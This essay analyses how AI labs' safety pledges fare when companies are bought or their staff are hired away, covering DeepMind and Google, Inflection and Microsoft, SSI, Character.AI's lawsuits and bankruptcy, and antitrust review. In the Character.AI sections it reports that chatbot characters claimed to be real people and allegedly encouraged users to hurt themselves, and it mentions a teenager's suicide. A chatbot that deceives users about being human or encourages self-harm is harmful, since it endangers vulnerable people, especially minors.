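In a reverse acquihire, a lab's safety promises usually stay with the remaining company while the people who were keeping them leave for the buyer. A full purchase keeps the promises and the people together, but the buyer controls both. Neither deal makes the buyer adopt the lab's mission unless the contract requires it. DeepMind's founders tried to get such terms from Google in 2014, and what followed is the longest record of how well such terms hold up.

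### Four carriers of a mission

A stated safety mission depends on the company's legal charter, its public pledges, the people who do its safety work, and control over its models. Control means holding a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and deciding who may use the model and for what.

| Carrier | Full purchase | Reverse acquihire |
|---|---|---|
| Legal charter | Stays in force until the buyer, as sole owner, changes it | Stays with the remaining company |
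| Public pledges | Stay with the company, now a subsidiary | Stay with the remaining company |
| Safety staff | Work for the buyer, if they stay | Go to whichever company wants them |
| Control over models | Passes to the buyer | Buyer and remaining company each control a copy |

From day to day, a lab's safety mission depends most on its staff. Suppose a lab has promised that an independent safety team will approve every release, and then the whole team leaves. The remaining company can nominally keep that promise by giving the job to one new employee who has never tested a model.

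The license causes a separate problem, because the startup's promises don't bind the buyer. If a startup has promised not to let police forces use its model, a buyer with its own copy can immediately sell it to them unless the license forbids it, and the startup will not have broken its promise.

### What DeepMind's founders got from Google

Demis Hassabis founded the London lab DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He did not need to sell it, because he had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that draws on 25 sources. But he wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating to get them without losing control of the lab. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million.

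Two conditions of the sale later became public. Hassabis said Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis and DeepMind, Suleyman was the most eager of the lab's leaders to press Google for the board.

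The public learned of the board only through a leak. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met, according to *Deep mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a Guardian article. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council that met only once, at Musk's company SpaceX. It is unclear whether the council and the board were the same body.

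Hodson found that the founders had also obtained something stronger, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It put DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), whenever it was created, under the control of an Ethics Board. AGI here means a program that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as a person. A source familiar with the sale described the contract, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it.

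The contract may give DeepMind weaker legal backing than the first source thought. It seems to apply only once AGI exists, and no outsider knows how it defines AGI or who decides when AGI has been reached. Even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might never qualify as AGI.

The other problem is enforcement. Google became DeepMind's only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. If Google and DeepMind were the only parties to the contract, Google would control both sides of any dispute. The founders would be in a much better position if they had signed as individuals, or if an outside board member could sue.

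Hassabis also had informal power. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and might have left with him. The lab's successes brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, was sympathetic. But this kind of power depends on particular people. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Suleyman moved from DeepMind to Google the same month.

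### From hospital records to the Pentagon

DeepMind's first public conflict over a promise was about patient data. Suleyman ran its health division, which built an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

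Suleyman had also set up an independent panel to review the division's work. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed at the idea, according to people Hodson interviewed. DeepMind's spokesperson did not recall this. Bracken left in December 2017. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by arguing that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly.

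Public criticism could embarrass Google but not stop it from taking over the division. The hospitals had more power than the panel because they had contracts, which DeepMind said it would transfer to Google only with their consent.

DeepMind's leaders also tried to change the lab's legal status. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The Verge identified the board as Google's technology review council, reportedly the company's highest review board. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

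The talks suggest that the 2014 contract had not given DeepMind's leaders the control they wanted. If an Ethics Board with the founders on it had already secured the technology, they would have had less reason to ask for a new structure.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the move as an effort to keep from falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Mallaby concludes that its popularity destroyed the incentives to release models gradually. Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". The merger also made the old conditions harder to apply, because it is hard to tell which parts of a jointly built model are DeepMind's technology.

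In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. On May 1, 2026, the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Some DeepMind staff tried to prevent this. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, wrote limits and oversight rules for government contracts and lobbied senior colleagues to adopt them. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts that nobody evaluated his proposal and Google quietly signed. He anticipates the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. It might have, but a company that means to keep a limit has to accept losing some customers. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned over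 Google's military contracts (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

The Pentagon agreement is hard to reconcile with the ban Hassabis described. That doesn't prove a breach of contract, since the 2014 terms are secret. They may have covered only the technology DeepMind owned then, or Google and the founders may have changed them. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles had not changed, and Google says it oversees its public-sector work.

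In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change". Hassabis still has influence, but for the first time none of the founders runs DeepMind day to day.

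The sale gave DeepMind more than twelve years under Hassabis in which it could afford research with no quick return, including the work on protein structures that won him a share of a Nobel prize. Founders who sell for the sake of the science might reasonably accept such a deal, but the record is much less encouraging for those who want a veto over how the buyer uses their technology.

### Inflection's pledges

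Suleyman later co-founded Inflection in 2022 and gave it more formal safety commitments than most startups have. It was a public benefit corporation. In July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary commitments at the White House, as listed in DailyAI's *Tech companies across the globe commit to fresh set of voluntary rules* (2024).

That October Inflection published *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), which covers nine areas. Its main safeguard was an in-house safety team that did not report to any product or technical group. The team could delay a launch or scrap a feature, and a model that failed its tests could not be released. Staff monitored for misuse around the clock, and automatic alerts went straight to an on-call safety expert. The legal team and the chief executive, Suleyman, reviewed all training data together.

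Parts of Inflection's policy were not yet in place. The company was recruiting specialists to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and was building a team to study the psychological effects of AI companions. It also planned to open its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, to the public by the end of the year.

Less than five months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and almost all the staff. Nearly everything in the policy depended on staff to carry it out, but it had no provisions covering a sale, the safety team's departure, or a licensee such as Microsoft. The policy would have been much stronger if it had required anyone who licensed a model to continue the monitoring.

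Inflection's charter offered little protection either. Only stockholders can enforce a public benefit corporation's duties, and Inflection's investors had waived their right to sue over the deal. The other large stockholders were presumably the founders, who had arranged the deal.

In May 2024, two months after the founders had moved, Inflection made a new and more demanding pledge as one of 16 organizations in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the UK government's press release, co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments a crucial step in managing the most severe risks of advanced AI.

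Each signatory had to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Details of the thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

Inflection seems to have missed that deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names Inflection among six signatories that had not yet published a framework. That version was still online in December 2025, ten months after the summit. Inflection's 2023 policy would not have been enough, because it sets no such thresholds.

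The reverse acquihire is an obvious explanation but perhaps only a partial one, because none of the other five companies (01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had lost its staff in a deal like Inflection's. Inflection had also stopped competing to build the next generation of models by November 2024, so it had less to write a framework about. Still, it could easily have published a short statement that it no longer built such models. The pledge was voluntary, so the other signatories and the two governments could only complain.

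### Suleyman's views at Microsoft

Suleyman argued in his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, that societies must find ways to contain powerful technologies, and he has kept warning about the risks of AI since he joined Microsoft. When he announced the company's superintelligence team in November 2025, he said its goal was "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay under human control and work on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. He wrote that nobody had yet given him a reassuring answer on how to contain and align a superintelligence. The next month he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

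Suleyman's views therefore seem to have survived the move better than Inflection's safeguards did. But he could change his mind or leave, and one executive's statement binds Microsoft much less than a published policy. Microsoft does have such a policy, and METR lists it among the published frameworks. Inflection's engineers thus moved to a company that made the same White House and Seoul commitments and, unlike Inflection, kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework.

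### Adept and Windsurf

Adept and Windsurf had promised less in public. In its 2022 launch announcement, Adept called its approach the safest path to general intelligence because its agents would work through ordinary software and learn from people's feedback at every step. Adept was arguing for a product design, and it set no standard that anyone could later accuse it of breaking.

Neither startup was among the seven companies that made safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 or the 16 that did so at Seoul. Adept's absence from the Seoul list is more notable because it was building its own models and its founders were still there. It may have made other promises, perhaps to its investors or customers. Amazon, which hired the founders a month after Seoul, had signed both sets of commitments.

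Windsurf's best-known promises were that it would not store business users' code or use it to train models. These promises were written into customer contracts, so a customer could sue over them, and they stayed with the company when Cognition bought it. The hospitals' contracts with DeepMind likewise gave a party outside the deal a right of its own.

### What Safe Superintelligence has promised

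Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is named after its mission. Its three founders announced the company in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to increase their systems' abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also said their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

SSI's founding announcement gives no test for whether safety is ahead of capabilities and names no outside body to hold the founders to their plan. Within about a year, one of the three founders who signed it was working at Meta. SSI was founded a month after the Seoul summit, and METR does not list it among the companies that have published a safety framework or among those that signed the summit's commitments without publishing one.

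Sutskever's refusal of Meta's offer is the best evidence that the promise is serious, since it cost him a great deal of money. But it is evidence of his own intentions, which may change for good reasons or bad ones. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that the public could see what it can do. Some of his investors have also reportedly been pressing for a product.

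If SSI releases a model before building a safe superintelligence, outsiders will struggle to tell whether Sutskever changed his mind about safety or gave in to his investors. An outside body with access to SSI's research could judge that better. A public benefit clause in SSI's charter would add little by itself, because only the stockholders could enforce it.

SSI will probably need more money as it adds computing power, and Dina says the company has no plans to sell anything soon. Its founders are therefore shielded from commercial pressure only as long as investors keep funding it.

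### Terms that could carry a mission through a deal

A founder who wants a mission to outlast a deal has to give someone else the right to enforce that mission. The table lists four possible terms.

| Term | Who could enforce it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use in the license | Remaining company, or an outside body that the contract names | Sue the buyer or end the license |
| Veto share held by an outside body | That body | Refuse consent before the deal closes |
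| Published transfer of safety duties | Consumer-protection authorities, if the buyer misleads its customers | Investigate and sue |
| Retained safety staff | Whoever has the promise in a contract, such as the founders | Sue, or leave with their stock |

A license can forbid military use or require the licensee to run certain tests before each release. The remaining company could sue over a breach, but it might not want to, particularly if the buyer owns part of it or supplies its computing power, as Nvidia does with several startups. It would also find it hard to prove a loss of its own, since the harm would fall on other people. And because the terms cover only the licensed technology, the engineers can still write a new model for the buyer, which is usually why the buyer hired them.

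The deal could strengthen the limit by putting money at stake. For example, the buyer could deposit $50 million for three years and get it back if it complied. If it broke the limit, the money would go to a named charity, which would give the charity a reason to watch closely. If the deposit instead went to the remaining company when the buyer complied, that company would have a reason to overlook a breach, because reporting it would lose the company $50 million.

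Even a well-designed deposit deters the buyer only if breaking the limit is worth less than $50 million to them, and a large defense contract may be worth far more. US courts also refuse to enforce sums that look like a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of harm.

The lab could give an independent trust one special share that carries a veto over certain transactions. The veto would have to cover non-exclusive licenses and waivers of claims over hiring, since the usual veto over a sale covers neither. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023, is a related arrangement. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, gained the right to elect some of the directors and eventually most of them.

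This is the strongest of the four terms because the trust can act before the buyer has the technology. The trust cannot stop anyone from resigning, as OpenAI's nonprofit board learned in 2023, but if staff left for the buyer anyway, the buyer would have to do without the license and the waiver. Investors would probably pay less for shares in a lab if an outside body could block its sale. Founders therefore have to adopt the veto early, when giving up some of the price is easier than it would be after a buyer has made an offer.

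The buyer and the startup could publish a list of every safety promise, naming the company responsible for each one after the deal. At Inflection, such a list would have shown who would watch for misuse of Pi and who would fix flaws in the models that Microsoft was licensed to resell. Most of the list would be hard to sue over. US authorities can act against companies that deceive consumers, but a vague promise to be responsible is hard to prove false. Journalists and lawmakers would mainly use the list to find out which company to question.

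Keeping a safety team at the remaining company is cheap compared with these deals. Ten people paid $400,000 a year each would cost $12 million over three years, less than 2% of what Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal. The buyer could also promise to keep the team together and preserve its power to delay a launch.

A buyer can still reorganize the lab after the deal. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind into its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. A promise to keep the staff would not have prevented the move, because Google kept them. The contract would have to specify whom the team reports to, which models it can test and what it can stop.

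The founders are the most plausible people to enforce such a promise. Executives' contracts often let them leave with their unvested stock if the employer cuts their role, and a founder could ask for the same right if the buyer weakened the safety team. A founder with $200 million unvested could then credibly threaten to leave, but might also be tempted to resign for the stock. The buyer could also offer the founder more money to give up the right, so it would be safer for an outside body to hold it.

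### Is the mission safer inside a large company?

A lab's safety work could plausibly improve after its people move to a larger company. A startup short of money may release a model before it has finished testing it, and it has few people to run the tests. Google's responsibility team alone had more people than all of Inflection, which employed about 70 when Microsoft made its deal. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, the main buyers in reverse acquihires, have all published frameworks for severe risks, according to METR.

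By contrast, Siegel Singh argues that when regulators do not examine these deals, the market ends up with less diverse technology, which reduces safety, among other things. She mentions safety only in passing and gives no evidence that it suffers. Her claim about safety could be true if independent labs try different approaches to making models safe, but not if most of them are skimping on safety to stay in business.

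Published frameworks are also only a start. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, in a letter published by the activist group PauseAI (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). A large company attracts this kind of attention more readily than a startup, which is a point in favor of moving to one. But the lawmakers could only write a letter, and they did so after the model had been released.

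A large company's chatbot can also harm more people than a startup's even if it is safer for each user. Suppose a startup's chatbot has 1 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them, while a large company's has 500 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000. The startup's chatbot harms 100 people and the large company's harms 5,000. If the startup's safety staff moved to the large company and made its chatbot just 2% safer, they would prevent as much harm as by making the startup's perfectly safe. They would need real authority over releases to do that, and the buyer decides whether they get it.

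The argument for the large company is fairly strong for Adept, which could not afford its original plan and had made few public commitments. It is weaker for DeepMind, which had cash and had negotiated specific conditions. Inflection is between them. Its staff joined a company with a better record on the Seoul promise, but no one has disclosed that the safety team kept its power to stop a launch after the move.

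Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years at the company to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation for AI research, with three senior colleagues. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, according to Axios. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing power.

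## Who answers for harm after the founders leave Character.AI?

Character.AI, its two founders and Google settled the first lawsuits over harm to young users in January 2026, so no court has decided how to divide responsibility among them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months later and is selling its chatbot. Anyone who sues now has more hope of collecting money from the founders or Google than from Character.AI, but will find it harder to prove a case against them.

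### Sewell Setzer's death came before the deal

Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, the chatbot model that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built there, citing its safety and fairness policies, according to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google still encouraged both men to stay and develop the technology, but they started work on their own company and left that November. The court took this account from the plaintiff's complaint, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case early must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

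Their app let people talk to fictional characters, celebrities and invented people, some of them labeled as therapists. Many of these characters insisted they were real when asked. The app was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024.

Sewell Setzer III, 14, began using Character.AI in April 2023. His parents noticed that he was spending more time alone and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

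Google's deal with Character.AI came five months after Sewell's death, so the deal did not cause it. Shazeer and De Freitas were still at the company when it designed the features that his family complained about. Their departure might have made the app safer or less safe for later users, but there is no good evidence either way.

Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, after the founders had gone back to work for Google. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* lists Character.AI, both founders and Google as defendants.

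### The case against Google

Google argued that the two companies were separate. It said it had neither made nor distributed the app, and had only invested in Character.AI and supplied it with services. Google had begun providing cloud computing in May 2023 and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others go ahead. To do so, she had to decide whether the app was a product. Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

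The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that the defendants had no automatic right to appeal immediately. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give other plaintiffs false hope.

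Garcia's first theory against Google was that it had supplied a component. A company can be liable for a finished product if the part it made was defective, or if it played a substantial role in building the part into the product and this made the product defective. Conway rejected the simplest version of the theory, reasoning that Google had not supplied a part if Character.AI had only used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. But Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app's design and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware.

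Garcia's second theory was that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing, which required her to allege that Google actually knew about it and gave substantial help. Conway relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own models for the first requirement, and on its cloud services, which Google had allegedly adapted to Character.AI's needs, for the second. Conway contrasted these with the services in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court found that Twitter had not aided terrorists who used its site like everyone else.

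The knowledge requirement looks like the weakest point in Garcia's case. Google's researchers had studied LaMDA, but knowing that an unreleased model might mislead people is not the same as knowing that another company's app was harming children. At trial, Garcia would have needed emails or testimony to connect the two.

Neither theory depended on the 2024 license. The license gave Google technology from the startup, so it did not make Google a supplier or a helper. The unjust enrichment claim was the closest to the license. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from models trained on users' conversations, including Sewell's. Conway held that this benefit was too indirect. She allowed the claim only because Garcia also alleged that Google had direct access to Sewell's data.

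A company that takes over another's business sometimes inherits its liabilities, for example when the deal amounts to a merger. Conway did not rule on any claim that Google had inherited Character.AI's liabilities in this way. Such a claim would have been hard to make, since Character.AI kept its app, its users and most of its staff.

Other courts need not follow an early ruling by one trial judge. If they did, they would probably divide liability like this after a reverse acquihire.

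| Where the harm happens | Remaining company | Departed founders | Licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's app, before the deal | Could be liable for the design | Could be liable for their own part in the design | Could be liable if it supplied a component or knowingly helped |
| Startup's app, after the deal | Could be liable for the design it keeps | Harder to blame once others redesign the app | Same test, and a license alone would not meet it |
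| Licensee's product, built on the startup's model | Could be liable as a component supplier | Depends on their work for the licensee | Could be liable as the maker |

The last row should worry a remaining company, because the company may have to answer for a model in someone else's product after losing the people who could fix that model.

Many buyers in these deals were already investors or suppliers, as Google was. A buyer with no earlier connection to the startup would be much safer from claims like Garcia's.

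### Could Garcia sue the founders in Florida?

Conway never decided whether her court had power over Shazeer and De Freitas. Garcia conceded that Florida's usual rules did not reach them, and argued instead that Character.AI was their alter ego, meaning that the company had no real existence apart from them. She would have had to prove three things:

- the founders dominated the company completely
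- they used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose
- that misuse injured her.

Garcia alleged that the founders set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". It is hard to believe they planned this in 2021, since nearly three years passed before they went back and the company they left still had millions of users. But Conway gave Garcia time to collect evidence on the point and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days.

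Conway postponed the question of whether to pierce the corporate veil, a step that would have made the founders answerable for the company's acts. The *Litigation Case Study* from the Center for Humane Technology, which worked with Garcia's side, goes too far in claiming that the ruling pierced the veil.

Leaving a company does not end a founder's liability for what he did there. Shazeer would be no harder to sue at Google or OpenAI than at Character.AI, though he would be difficult to blame for features Character.AI added after he left.

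### What the settlements left open

A court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. According to ABC 17 News, the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

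Outsiders cannot tell who paid without seeing the terms. Google may have paid most of the money because it had the most, or very little because its lawyers thought the case against it was weak. A settlement is not an admission of fault, so the agreements left all the main questions open, including whether Google had supplied a component and whether a chatbot's output is speech.

Companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs. Such a promise from Character.AI might be worth little now that the company is bankrupt, so a founder negotiating a similar deal would be wise to ask the buyer for the same promise.

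The day after the settlement became public, Kentucky filed the first lawsuit by a US state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI and both founders as defendants, but not Google. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state asked for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits.

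An injunction would have little effect on the two founders, who no longer ran the product, so Kentucky presumably named them for their earlier conduct and their ability to pay. By leaving Google out, Kentucky avoids the hardest part of Garcia's case but cannot collect from the richest company Garcia sued.

### Why did Character.AI restrict minors?

Character.AI made its largest safety change in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The company's leaders had made smaller changes before Karandeep Anand became chief executive that June. These included new limits on its models' responses to minors, which they announced the week Garcia sued.

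Outside pressure best explains the ban. Several states had begun investigating the company after Garcia's lawsuit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Under Conway's ruling, the lack of age checks could count as a design defect. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, without accusing them of wrongdoing, ordered Character.AI, Google's parent company and five others to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee the same month. When Character.AI announced the ban in October, it cited recent news reports and questions from regulators.

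Anand may also deserve some credit, because the company had gone eight months after the lawsuit without taking this step. It could probably afford to, since minors held about 2.1 million of its more than 21 million US accounts, according to figures from state attorneys general in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). But minors may have used the app more than adults did, and some had no doubt given a false age.

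In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general called Character.AI's limits on minors incomplete and pointed out that nothing compelled the company to keep them. Kentucky had just alleged, in a new filing in its lawsuit, that the chatbots sometimes encouraged users to hurt themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*).

### What is left for people with claims

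Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that in 2025 it spent $10 million a month on computing, and its revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month.

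A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company, though states can usually continue to enforce consumer-protection law. The pause does not automatically extend to founders or licensees. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people already harmed generally cannot sue the buyer and have to claim a share of the sale price.

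That share will probably be small. Faisal reports that Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the chatbot, offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brought the total above $32 million. Disney offered another $20 million for a license and certain legal claims. The cash totals $44.7 million, less than 2% of what Google paid in 2024. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so that sum would have covered little more than five months of losses. The company will also have to pay lawyers and other creditors.

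Character.AI used some of Google's money to buy out investors, and US law sometimes lets creditors recover such payments from the recipients. Claimants would have to show that the company was insolvent at the time or kept too little money to operate. The federal rule covers payments made up to two years before a bankruptcy filing, slightly too short a period for one made in August 2024, but state laws often allow four years. It would be hard to prove that a startup was insolvent just after a $2.7 billion deal, especially as it survived another two years.

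Disney's part of the sale looks much like a second reverse acquihire. Disney hired Anand in September 2026, and he took many of his technical staff with him, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026). Disney's license is non-exclusive, as Google's was. The sale announcement does not specify which legal claims Disney is buying. If they include claims over the hiring, the purchase would protect Disney the way a waiver protected Microsoft in the Inflection deal.

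The states have focused on what the chatbot's new owner may do. Their coalition proposed nine conditions for a sale, but the company's 48-page template contract for bidders included none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

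The company then announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, would not receive any accounts or data belonging to users under 18 and was committed to high standards of safety and privacy. Smirks and Pangs is a shell that a venture fund formed in November, so it has no record to judge that commitment by.

Excluding minors' accounts from the sale does not stop the new owner from letting minors back in later. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale at a hearing scheduled for December 7 and 8, and it could make the limits on minors a condition of approval. The buyer would then face a court order if it dropped the limits, which neither the founders nor Google ever faced.

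## Can competition authorities stop or undo these deals?

Competition authorities can challenge a reverse acquihire even when the companies had no duty to notify them, but no US or European authority appears to have blocked or reversed one. The UK and German authorities decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection amounted to a merger. The UK authority cleared it, and the German authority found that it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection had too few German users. The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq but is unlikely to try to unwind it.

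### When must companies notify the US agencies?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act determines which deals companies must report to US authorities in advance. *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), an article by the law firm Torys, puts the main HSR threshold at $133.9 million from February 2026. The Clayton Act, which determines which deals are illegal, has no threshold. It forbids a company to acquire "any part" of another's stock or assets if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. A $50 million deal can therefore be illegal even if nobody had to report it.

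For HSR purposes, a license usually counts as an asset only if it is exclusive. The Federal Trade Commission's staff have long taken this view, because an exclusive license gives the buyer the right to stop everyone else from using the technology. Microsoft's $620 million license from Inflection was far above the threshold, but it was non-exclusive. However, a license's actual terms matter more than its label. If Amazon's $380 million license restricted Covariant's other sales, as the whistleblower alleged, the agencies could argue that Amazon had acquired an asset and should have filed.

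The rule for buying shares is simpler, since the HSR Act covers voting stock. Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI would have needed a filing only if the shares had voting rights.

The agencies can also look past how a deal is structured. Under a federal rule, any device companies use to avoid filing "shall be disregarded", and the substance of the transaction determines whether they had to file. Three senators quoted the rule in a February 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The rule is easy to apply when a buyer splits a $200 million purchase into two of $100 million, because ignoring the split leaves a single reportable purchase.

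The rule is harder to apply to a reverse acquihire. The agency would have to show that the companies chose the structure to avoid filing, and Competition on the Merits argues that most would have chosen it anyway. The agency would also have to show that the buyer acquired assets in substance. If a court decided that neither employees nor a non-exclusive license counted as assets, there would be nothing to report, even if the court disregarded the deal's formal structure.

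Buyers who say they only wanted speed have a weak defense, because merger review causes much of the delay in an acquisition. An email recommending a license because "we can't wait for merger review" would help the agency's case more than the buyer's.

Even a successful case would cost a large buyer little. The maximum fine for failing to file is a little over $50,000 a day. If Nvidia owed that for every day since it announced the Groq deal in December 2025, the total would be less than $20 million, about 0.1% of the deal's reported value.

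### Can the Clayton Act reach a license and some job offers?

US officials say the Clayton Act covers these deals, but no court seems to have tested the claim. A senior Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff member argued in March 2026 that reverse acquihires clearly amount to acquisitions of assets (Koenig 2026, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*). But Ryan Quillian, a Covington & Burling lawyer who used to work at the FTC, told an American Bar Association panel in May that the act would be hard to apply because often no assets or voting stock change hands (McKee and Alhorr 2026, *Acquihires and Labor Markets*).

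The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* raises another difficulty, that a non-exclusive license does not transfer control of a company. This matters less under the Clayton Act than the article suggests, because the Act covers acquiring "any part" of a company's assets, which a buyer can do without controlling the company. It is harder to say whether permission to use technology, together with the people who built it, is an asset at all.

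Other laws give the agencies little more power to challenge these deals. Quillian thought the harm was too speculative for a case under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. He also noted that courts doubt whether the FTC's own statute extends much beyond the other antitrust laws.

### How the UK decided that Microsoft's hiring was a merger

*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is the fullest official analysis of a reverse acquihire. It omits the prices and many other details as confidential, but explains the legal reasoning step by step.

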